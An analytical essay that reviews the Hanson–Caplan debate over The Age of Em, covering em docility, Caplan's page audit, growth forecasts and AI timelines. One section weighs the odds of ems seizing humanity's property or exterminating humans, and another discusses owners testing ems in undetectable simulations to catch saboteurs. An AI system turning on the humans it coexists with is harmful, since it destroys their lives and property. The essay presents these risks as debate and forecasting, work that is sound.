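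Hanson accepts that copying would remove one of these rents, because an owner who had tested a few dozen copies of a captain would know how good a sailor he is. But the owner still wouldn't know whether today's storm was bad enough to justify staying in port. Hanson says that most information rents in modern jobs come from this sort of local knowledge, and that copies would still differ in training and experience. Angry workers can also damage a business in ways that are hard to detect, sullen ones can put off customers and colleagues, and frightened ones think less clearly.

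This answers Caplan's third and fourth steps as he stated them, because ignorance about ability is not the only selfish reason to treat workers well. But copying might remove more of the rent than Hanson allows. An owner could give the same job to ten copies and compare them. If nine sail and one stays in port, the storm probably wasn't too bad. Hanson also expects ems to spend some time in simulations they can't tell from reality, and says ems who suspect a simulation are especially loyal. An owner could use simulations to catch shirkers and saboteurs. Such checks would be cheap for the short, repetitive jobs Hanson gives to spurs, but expensive for a manager whose decisions take years to work out.

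In a comment on Caplan's July post, Peter McCluskey argued that human owners would have difficulty supervising ems. If owners checked on their workers once a day, an ordinary em would go about three or four subjective years between inspections, like a sailor on one of the longest voyages of past centuries. Owners could hire fast ems as overseers, but then somebody would have to watch the overseers. McCluskey also expected em managers to feel empathy for em workers.

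In *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition*, Hanson discusses a collection of mid-1800s writings by Southern planters, who had trouble with their overseers. Few overseers had a stake in the farm's profits, and owners could see this year's harvest more easily than long-term harm to the slaves. The collection also changed Hanson's mind about why owners used pain. Most beatings seemed to enforce rules about washing, clothes, church, marriage and so on, and had little to do with making slaves work harder. If such rules were wasteful, as a libertarian would expect, competition should leave fewer people living like slaves. Hanson acknowledges that competition should leave more people living that way if the rules were efficient.

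### Would owners choose docile ems?

Caplan expected ems to be docile because owners of docile slaves don't have to spend resources on scaring them. He noted that planters sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" for this purpose.

Hanson replied that docility would be worth so much only if em slaves often rebelled at great cost, in which case free workers would have an advantage over them. Free workers would also have an advantage if owners bred rebellion out, because the resulting slaves would be bad at taking the initiative, thinking creatively and persuading others. He also looked at personality research, which classes docility under passivity. Passivity goes most strongly with neuroticism, and neurotic people are less productive, but it also goes with agreeableness, which helps in most jobs. A small number of top actors, musicians and athletes already supply the whole world, and they aren't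 especially docile.

All this evidence comes from free workers, and an owner might value obedience more than an employer does. Still, the evidence makes Caplan's extreme version hard to believe. His example of Soviet scientists doesn't support it, since they were frightened rather than docile, and an owner wouldn't need to frighten truly docile ems. At the Soho Forum he compared ems to dogs, which people bred from wolves. But breeders could create animals that had never existed before, whereas Hanson assumes that nobody can redesign an em's mind. Unless tweaks could make ems much more docile, an owner could get no one more docile than the most docile person who was also excellent at the job.

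### The five-page audit

Docility also comes up repeatedly in Caplan's audit of five randomly chosen pages of the book (189, 216, 241, 304 and 336). In *Hanson's Predictions*, he quoted 23 passages from these pages and commented on each. The audit led him to call the book 80% wrong, while Hanson counted 63%.

In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set aside four passages: one that Caplan said he couldn't judge, one where Caplan disputed the word "participate", and two that Hanson thought Caplan had misread. Caplan accepted seven of the other 19 and disputed twelve, which gives Hanson's figure of 63% wrong. Six of the twelve objections depended on Caplan's view that ems would be robot-like. For example, Hanson had suggested that ems might claim temporary mental illness to escape social duties because they never get physically sick, and Caplan answered that robot-like ems wouldn't make excuses.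 Hanson said that without these six objections, Caplan would have found him only 31% wrong.

The percentages depend heavily on how one counts. Caplan marked three passages "very vague, but ok", and Hanson scored them as agreement. If those three don't count as agreement and the four excluded passages go back in, Caplan accepted only four of 23. That leaves 83% not accepted, close to his 80%. Hanson got 31% by counting all six docility passages as correct. Leaving them out gives six disputes in 13, or 46%. On the other hand, Hanson could have blamed two more disputes on Caplan's picture of ems, because one assumes that ems are robot-like and the other that they own nothing.

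Even if the 19 passages had been unrelated, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way, too large to distinguish 63% from 80%. The passages were also related, since four of the six docility disputes came from page 304, which is about em identity. A different page could have changed the score a lot. The audit can't measure the book's accuracy because the two disputants were the only judges. It does suggest that docility affects more of the book than Hanson had thought, since about a third of the passages he counted depended on it.

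### Could humans survive the em era?

If ems are as docile as Caplan expects, humans have little to fear. Caplan (2016) thought humans would remain in charge of robot-like ems, but that human-like ems would probably do terrible things to the first humans who met them. So if Hanson persuades us that ems would keep their personalities, we also need to know why they would leave humans alone.

In The Age of Em, Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that humans become the retirees of the em world. We don't kill today's retirees and take their savings, partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial systems we all rely on, and partly because we have social ties to them. Ems might refrain for the same reasons if they shared those systems with humans and maintained social ties to them.

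Caplan objected that ems would have to refrain from seizing humanity's property for a very long time. If each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing it, the chance that at least one of 100 generations would do so is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. Caplan gives this as around 40% per calendar year. Over two years, the chance would be about 63%. He expected the risk to rise over time, because ems would develop a separate identity and vastly outnumber humans, who would own most of the wealth and no longer contribute anything.

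Hanson replied that Caplan took him to be offering more reassurance than he could give. He said that "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry", and that he could say little about what would happen after the em era. Caplan told him to set guarantees aside. Caplan's argument implied that humans would probably be wiped out one year into the em era, and he asked Hanson whether that argument was wrong and, if so, why.

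Hanson didn't dispute Caplan's calculation in his answer, but he could have. At his typical em speed, 100 generations in a calendar year would last only ten subjective years each. With 25-year generations, there would be 40 in a year and the risk would be 18%. If a generation is the time before an em has to retire, which Hanson puts at up to a few centuries, the risk could be below 3%. Caplan also treats the risk in each generation as independent. If safety depends mostly on something lasting, such as whether ems and humans share a legal system, the danger would build up more slowly. And Caplan gives no evidence for his 0.5% risk per generation. At 0.1%, even 100 generations would produce a risk of only about 10%. Still, human property would have to stay safe through a thousand years or more of em history, and shared laws and social ties seem a weak guarantee for that long.

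Hanson and Caplan also disagreed about how bad failure would be. On a scale from 0 for the worst future to 10 for the best, Hanson gave 2 to a future in which humans never develop AI and eventually die out naturally, and 5 to one that reaches the em stage. If biological humans went extinct a year later, he would lower the 5 to 4.9. Caplan (2016) was appalled and said that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, however many ems there were. Hanson replied in the comments that a loss of 0.1 is a huge harm if the future as a whole is hugely valuable.

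Hanson and Caplan debated in New York on 17 October 2016. The resolution was "Robots will eventually dominate the world and eliminate human abilities to earn wages", with Hanson in favour and Caplan against (Soho Forum, 2016). *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?* (Skenazy, 2016) reports that Hanson expected firms to copy the most brilliant workers, while Caplan asked why anyone would copy people who might want to kill us. Caplan also doubted that many people would volunteer for a scan that killed them. Hanson thought they might once they had seen others do it and met the resulting ems. Equal numbers of audience members changed their minds in each direction.

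Caplan wrote afterwards that Hanson had eventually admitted to a 30% chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30%, and wasn't sure what he had said. He didn't give a lower figure.

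## Could the economy double every month, and would ems arrive before other AI?

Caplan thought the book's craziest forecast was about economic growth. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, growing a little under 5% a year. Hanson thought an em economy might double every month, week or even day, and he used one month as his working figure for the rest of the book. Monthly doubling would multiply output by about 4,000 in a year, and by about 17 million if the era lasted two years. A commenter on Hanson's reply to Caplan used cement production as a rough measure of industry and estimated that, at this rate, ems could surround the sun with thin solar cells in about two years.

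### Factories that copy themselves

Hanson bases the estimate first on how fast machines can make more machines. In a passage Alexander quotes, Hanson writes that machine shops and factories take one to three months to produce machines similar in quantity, variety and value to the ones they contain. He also cites 3D printers that can print about half of their own parts in three days. A printer could copy itself in about a week if the other half took as long, or in about five weeks if the other half took ten times as long.

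Factories can't make workers, who take decades to grow up, so the economy doesn't grow this fast today. Ems would remove that limit, since a factory could make the computers they run on. *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, a short piece Hanson wrote when GPT-3 was news, extends the argument to any human-level AI. Once factories can make everything needed to build and run factories, he says, the whole economy can double every few months.

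But the factory figures leave out a lot. Much of the value of a factory's output pays for materials that somebody else had to dig up or make, and most of an economy's capital isn't machine tools. Including buildings, roads and power lines, a typical country's capital is worth about three times its yearly output. Even if such an economy consumed nothing and reinvested everything, it would take about two years to double. Ems would need much less housing and transport than people do, and they could run their machines all night, so their economy could probably double in well under two years. But doubling in one month would be 24 times as fast, and examples from workshops don't show that ems could do that. Hanson mentions older designs for almost fully self-copying systems, which would have needed 6 to 12 months.

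His second argument is from history. He gave rounded figures in *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, an Info-Tech Research Group podcast interview from about ten years after the book. Humanity's capacity doubled about every 250,000 years in forager times, every thousand years in farming times and every 20 years in the last century. So growth sped up about 250-fold with farming and 50-fold with industry. If the next jump is of similar size, the economy will double every one to five months. The book estimated a faster doubling time of one week to one month. Hanson called it a weak clue, but one of the few concrete ones.

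Two jumps are very little data for a trend. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to a later post in which Hanson used the same trend, asks how anyone can know when such a trend applies. To predict whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would wipe out humanity, it argues, you would work out the bomb's effects, and the length of past economic transitions would be irrelevant. A comment under the piece, evidently Hanson's, complains that the critic offers no other basis for estimating rates. It's fair to ask this of a rival forecaster, but a reader could also conclude that nobody knows the rate. The factory argument has gaps, but it is more useful than the trend argument because it looks at causes.

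### Caplan's bottlenecks

Caplan found the 3D printer argument superficially appealing but saw no appeal in the historical one. He thought hundreds of bottlenecks would slow growth, and that zoning alone could be enough to slow it. Ems would presumably start wherever the rules were friendliest, but even the friendliest governments impose many hurdles, especially on a technology that threatens those in power. Good locations and natural resources would run short. If ems were bad at any crucial task, biological humans would have to do it at their usual slow pace. Hanson's working figure has the economy doubling 180 times as often as it does now, but Caplan said he'd be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. He gave Hanson's claim a prior probability near zero, because almost all fantastic claims are false.

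Hanson answered that one could have made the same argument against the jumps to farming and industry. Obstacles probably did delay those eras, but people eventually overcame them. Regulation may delay the em era too, and he said his book is mainly about what happens afterwards. He asked whether Caplan thought the obstacles would last forever, even if removing them might quickly let one city or nation dominate the world. He also suspected that in 1850 Caplan would have given manned flight very low odds.

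Caplan pointed out that people had already flown by 1850, in balloons. More seriously, he argued that monthly doubling means overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks, since bigger and faster changes meet more obstacles. He could believe in a 1% chance of ems within a century. But if ems did come, he thought one in a million was a generous estimate of the chance that they would lead to monthly doubling. He thought Hanson was mechanically applying standard growth theory to a situation it was never meant for, and that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would agree with this criticism.

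One in a million is far too confident. By the same reasoning, someone in 1700 who knew only economies that took about a thousand years to double could have ruled out the industrial era. Caplan's point about politics also looks weaker in subjective time. A month would feel like about 83 years to ems at Hanson's typical speed, so the economy would seem to them to grow more slowly than ours does to us. They would have plenty of time between doublings to debate permits, at least among themselves. But Caplan is right about physical obstacles, since faster thinking wouldn't make concrete set or ships cross oceans any sooner.

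Hanson partly concedes this in the Info-Tech Research Group interview, saying that society's ability to adapt has long limited how fast technology can change. He adds that a fast-growing part of the economy can sometimes drop a slow part, as industry did with subsistence farmers. Ems might get around a slow zoning board this way by building somewhere else, but they would still need energy and ore. Hanson accepts that an AI economy might eventually reach limits on both, but thinks it could grow a lot before then. An em economy would probably grow many times faster than ours, but monthly doubling looks optimistic.

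Other forecasts in the book depend on the exact growth rate. Hanson expects little long-distance trade, because goods would lose much of their value on the way. He also expects high interest rates to hold back space travel. Calum Chace, a writer on AI, objected that people would settle other worlds to avoid the risk of all living in one place. In *Chace on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that he had said only that high interest rates discourage every long-term project, not that nobody would go. Interest rates would discourage such projects far less if the economy took two years to double.

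Some economists now take explosive growth seriously. Cole (2026) reports in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* that Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, who also leads research at the AI company Anthropic, thinks fully automating AI research could trigger a growth explosion within three years. Korinek studied financial crises until 2015, so he didn't come to the subject from science fiction, as Caplan expected Hanson's supporters to. But he is talking about machines that speed up research, and his forecast is much looser than one of output doubling every month.

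In his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg had already called workers that can be copied "economic plutonium" and expected radical growth whether the copies were ems or some other AI. If he's right, the growth argument could hold even if other AI arrives first, though most of the rest of the book depends on ems coming first.

### Four hundred years of AI research

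In *AGI Timelines* (2016), McCluskey called the slow arrival of other AI one of the book's most important assumptions. Hanson guessed that ems were about a century away. He admitted that AI researchers generally expected human-level AI in less than 50 years, but he preferred his own informal poll. He asked experienced AI researchers he met how far their own field had come in the past twenty years, and they typically said 5 to 10% of the way to human ability. At that rate, reaching human ability would take 200 to 400 years in total.

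It's reasonable to ask experts about the past, which they know better than the future. But Alexander complained that Hanson held ems and other AI to different standards. Hanson rejected formal surveys of hundreds of AI researchers as possibly biased, but for ems, as far as Alexander could tell, he relied on a few hopeful articles by enthusiastic futurists and didn't ask a single neuroscientist.

Alexander's second, stronger complaint is that Hanson's extrapolation assumes a steady pace, although a richer world could spend more on AI research. Hanson argues in the book that extra funding usually brings much less than proportionate progress, citing a 2011 study by Alston and colleagues. Alexander found that the study related crop productivity to government spending on agricultural research. He added that private research funding usually has a much larger effect than public funding.

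Even modest acceleration in AI research would bring other AI before ems, reversing Hanson's order. Suppose researchers covered 5% of the distance in the first twenty years and the pace then doubled every twenty years. They would need about 66 more years to finish, compared with 380 at a steady pace. If they had covered 10% instead, they would need about 48. Either way, they would finish within Hanson's century.

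Alexander also disliked Hanson's dismissal of an AI that rapidly improves itself, which the book compares to a comic-book super-villain plot. He thought such an AI was no weirder than a civilization that passes from humans to ems within a year or two. To him, Hanson's scenario was the one that resembled science fiction. *Star Wars* put human pilots in its starfighters because audiences want characters like themselves, and he suspected that ems similarly kept people at the centre of the future.

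Hanson treated the scenario's likelihood as a side question in his reply, so he didn't answer Alexander's criticisms of the poll and the funding study.

Hanson did answer Chace, who found it dogmatic to insist that AI would produce little of interest before ems arrived. He said that guessing one event will come first is no more dogmatic than guessing the other will. That's true, but whether a forecast is dogmatic depends on how its author treats contrary evidence, such as the surveys.

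Chace also expected a series of rough approximations before anyone made a perfect copy of a person. Hanson agreed, but said that rough copies would be of little use in most jobs. He noted that people on recreational drugs are very good emulations of their normal selves but much less valuable at work. This makes it harder for ems to arrive before other AI. An emulation has to be almost perfect before it earns much, whereas a half-finished AI can already translate documents or write code, and its sales help pay for the next version.

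### Could anyone copy a brain?

Alexander thought that engineers rarely get anywhere by copying biology. They built cars by working out the physics of combustion engines, not by imitating muscle, and the Wright brothers' first plane didn't flap its wings. He expected the same with minds. In 2016, the OpenWorm project was still reluctant to say that its simulated nematode, a worm with a few hundred neurons, behaved much like a real one. A $1.3 billion attempt to simulate a small part of a rat's brain had become a famous failure. Nobody was sure how much small molecules or glial cells (the brain's non-neuron cells) mattered to how a brain works.

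Sandberg was friendlier to the idea of emulation and had done a lot of work on it himself. He thought Hanson had done too little to make it plausible, given how many readers would find it hard to believe. As a result, he felt, the book seemed to assume something outrageous and work out the consequences. Hanson repeated the complaint in his survey of reviews but didn't answer it there.

He answered the physicist Richard Jones at greater length. Jones argued that anyone who knows a computer chip's logic can copy it and ignore the underlying physics, because engineers designed the chip with a digital layer. He said evolution had no reason to give brains such a layer, and that when a brain processes information, changes in the shape of large molecules remodel its connections. Jones concluded that the brain's basic unit of computing is the molecule rather than the neuron, and that an emulation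 would need a molecularly accurate model of how brains develop and change.

Hanson first called this generic scepticism and said he would rather trust experts in each field. Jones complained on Twitter that Hanson was arguing from authority, and pointed to his own more than 4,000 words of technical argument. Hanson then replied in detail in *Reply to Jones on Ems*. He said evolution does use modular designs, since bodies have organs and one main blood system that moves almost everything around. Some programmable chips can also rewire themselves as they run. Lungs and bones are made of molecules too, yet engineers have replaced the functions of many organs without modelling each molecule. Randomness is easy to simulate. A system that processes signals has to keep them fairly separate from everything else inside it, so an emulator needs to reproduce only the signals. His main evidence was that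 200,000 people have artificial ears.

The point about signals is good, because a brain that depended on the exact position of every molecule could hardly survive a mild fever. But an artificial ear only passes sound to a living brain, which learns to interpret it, and the ear doesn't have to store anyone's memories. Hanson also says that most people who think ems are possible expect to need scans with a lot of chemical detail, which partly supports Jones. Neither man could say how much chemical detail is enough, which somebody would need to know to estimate when ems will arrive.

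Brain mapping has advanced a lot since then. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of a whole adult fruit fly brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and in 2025 the MICrONS project published one of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. But a wiring diagram shows only which neurons connect, while an emulation also has to reproduce how they respond and how experience changes them. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's.

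### The order of arrival, ten years on

Other AI has advanced much faster. At the pace in Hanson's poll, it would have moved only 2.5 to 5 percentage points closer to human ability since 2016. Yet by September 2026, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson no longer expected anyone to need him to prove a theorem again, according to a quotation in Tabarrok's *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026). AI systems can now often complete enormous software projects if the results are easy to check, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved up his median estimate, from late 2029 to mid-2028, for when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI for software engineering.

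Hanson kept to his long timelines well into the era of language models. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put human-level AI at least a century away, perhaps several. In his piece from the GPT-3 years, his median date was 2150, and he was "pretty sure" it wouldn't happen within thirty years and offered to bet on that. In 1983, some impressive demonstrations had fooled him into leaving his physics degree for nine years of AI research, and he had since learned that such demonstrations had appeared every decade since 1950. He preferred to judge AI's progress by its share of world income, which was very small. He still guessed that ems were slightly more likely than systems based on language models to reach human level first.

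The share of income that goes to AI is a sensible check on hype, but it rises late. Employers can spend very little on AI until it can do most of a job and then spend a great deal soon afterwards, so a low share is weak evidence about how far away that point is.

In the Info-Tech interview, Hanson says he now fears, and maybe expects, that the em future will be delayed longer than he had hoped. He says ems are "not obviously" the first kind of AI we will get, though he still sees a substantial chance that they will be the first to reach human level. He puts the chance of the scenario at 1% or more, compared with at least 5% in the 2018 preface. Both figures are minimums, so the lower one doesn't prove that he has changed his mind. He thinks our civilization has damaged its ability to evolve culturally, and that it will peak, decline and give way to others before ems appear. He gives this,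 rather than progress in other AI, as the main reason for the delay.

The claim that ems will come first now looks wrong. Hanson assumed that other AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. For that to happen now, AI would have to stall or go backwards for decades while brain science kept advancing. The decline he fears would presumably slow both fields.

None of this refutes the book's account of what would happen if cheap ems came first. The argument that copying drives wages down to the cost of hardware is as good as it was in 2016, but it is less likely to ever apply. If ems arrive second, they will have to compete with machines that were not copied from brains, and employers may not want trillions of ems.

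The growth forecast is easier to defend, because it requires only workers that factories can make. Hanson predicted that the economy would double every few months, more than 60 times faster than now, once any human-level AI was as cheap to rent as a human worker. Caplan's doubts about zoning and raw materials apply equally to that economy, so their disagreement about growth may be settled even if no one ever makes an em.
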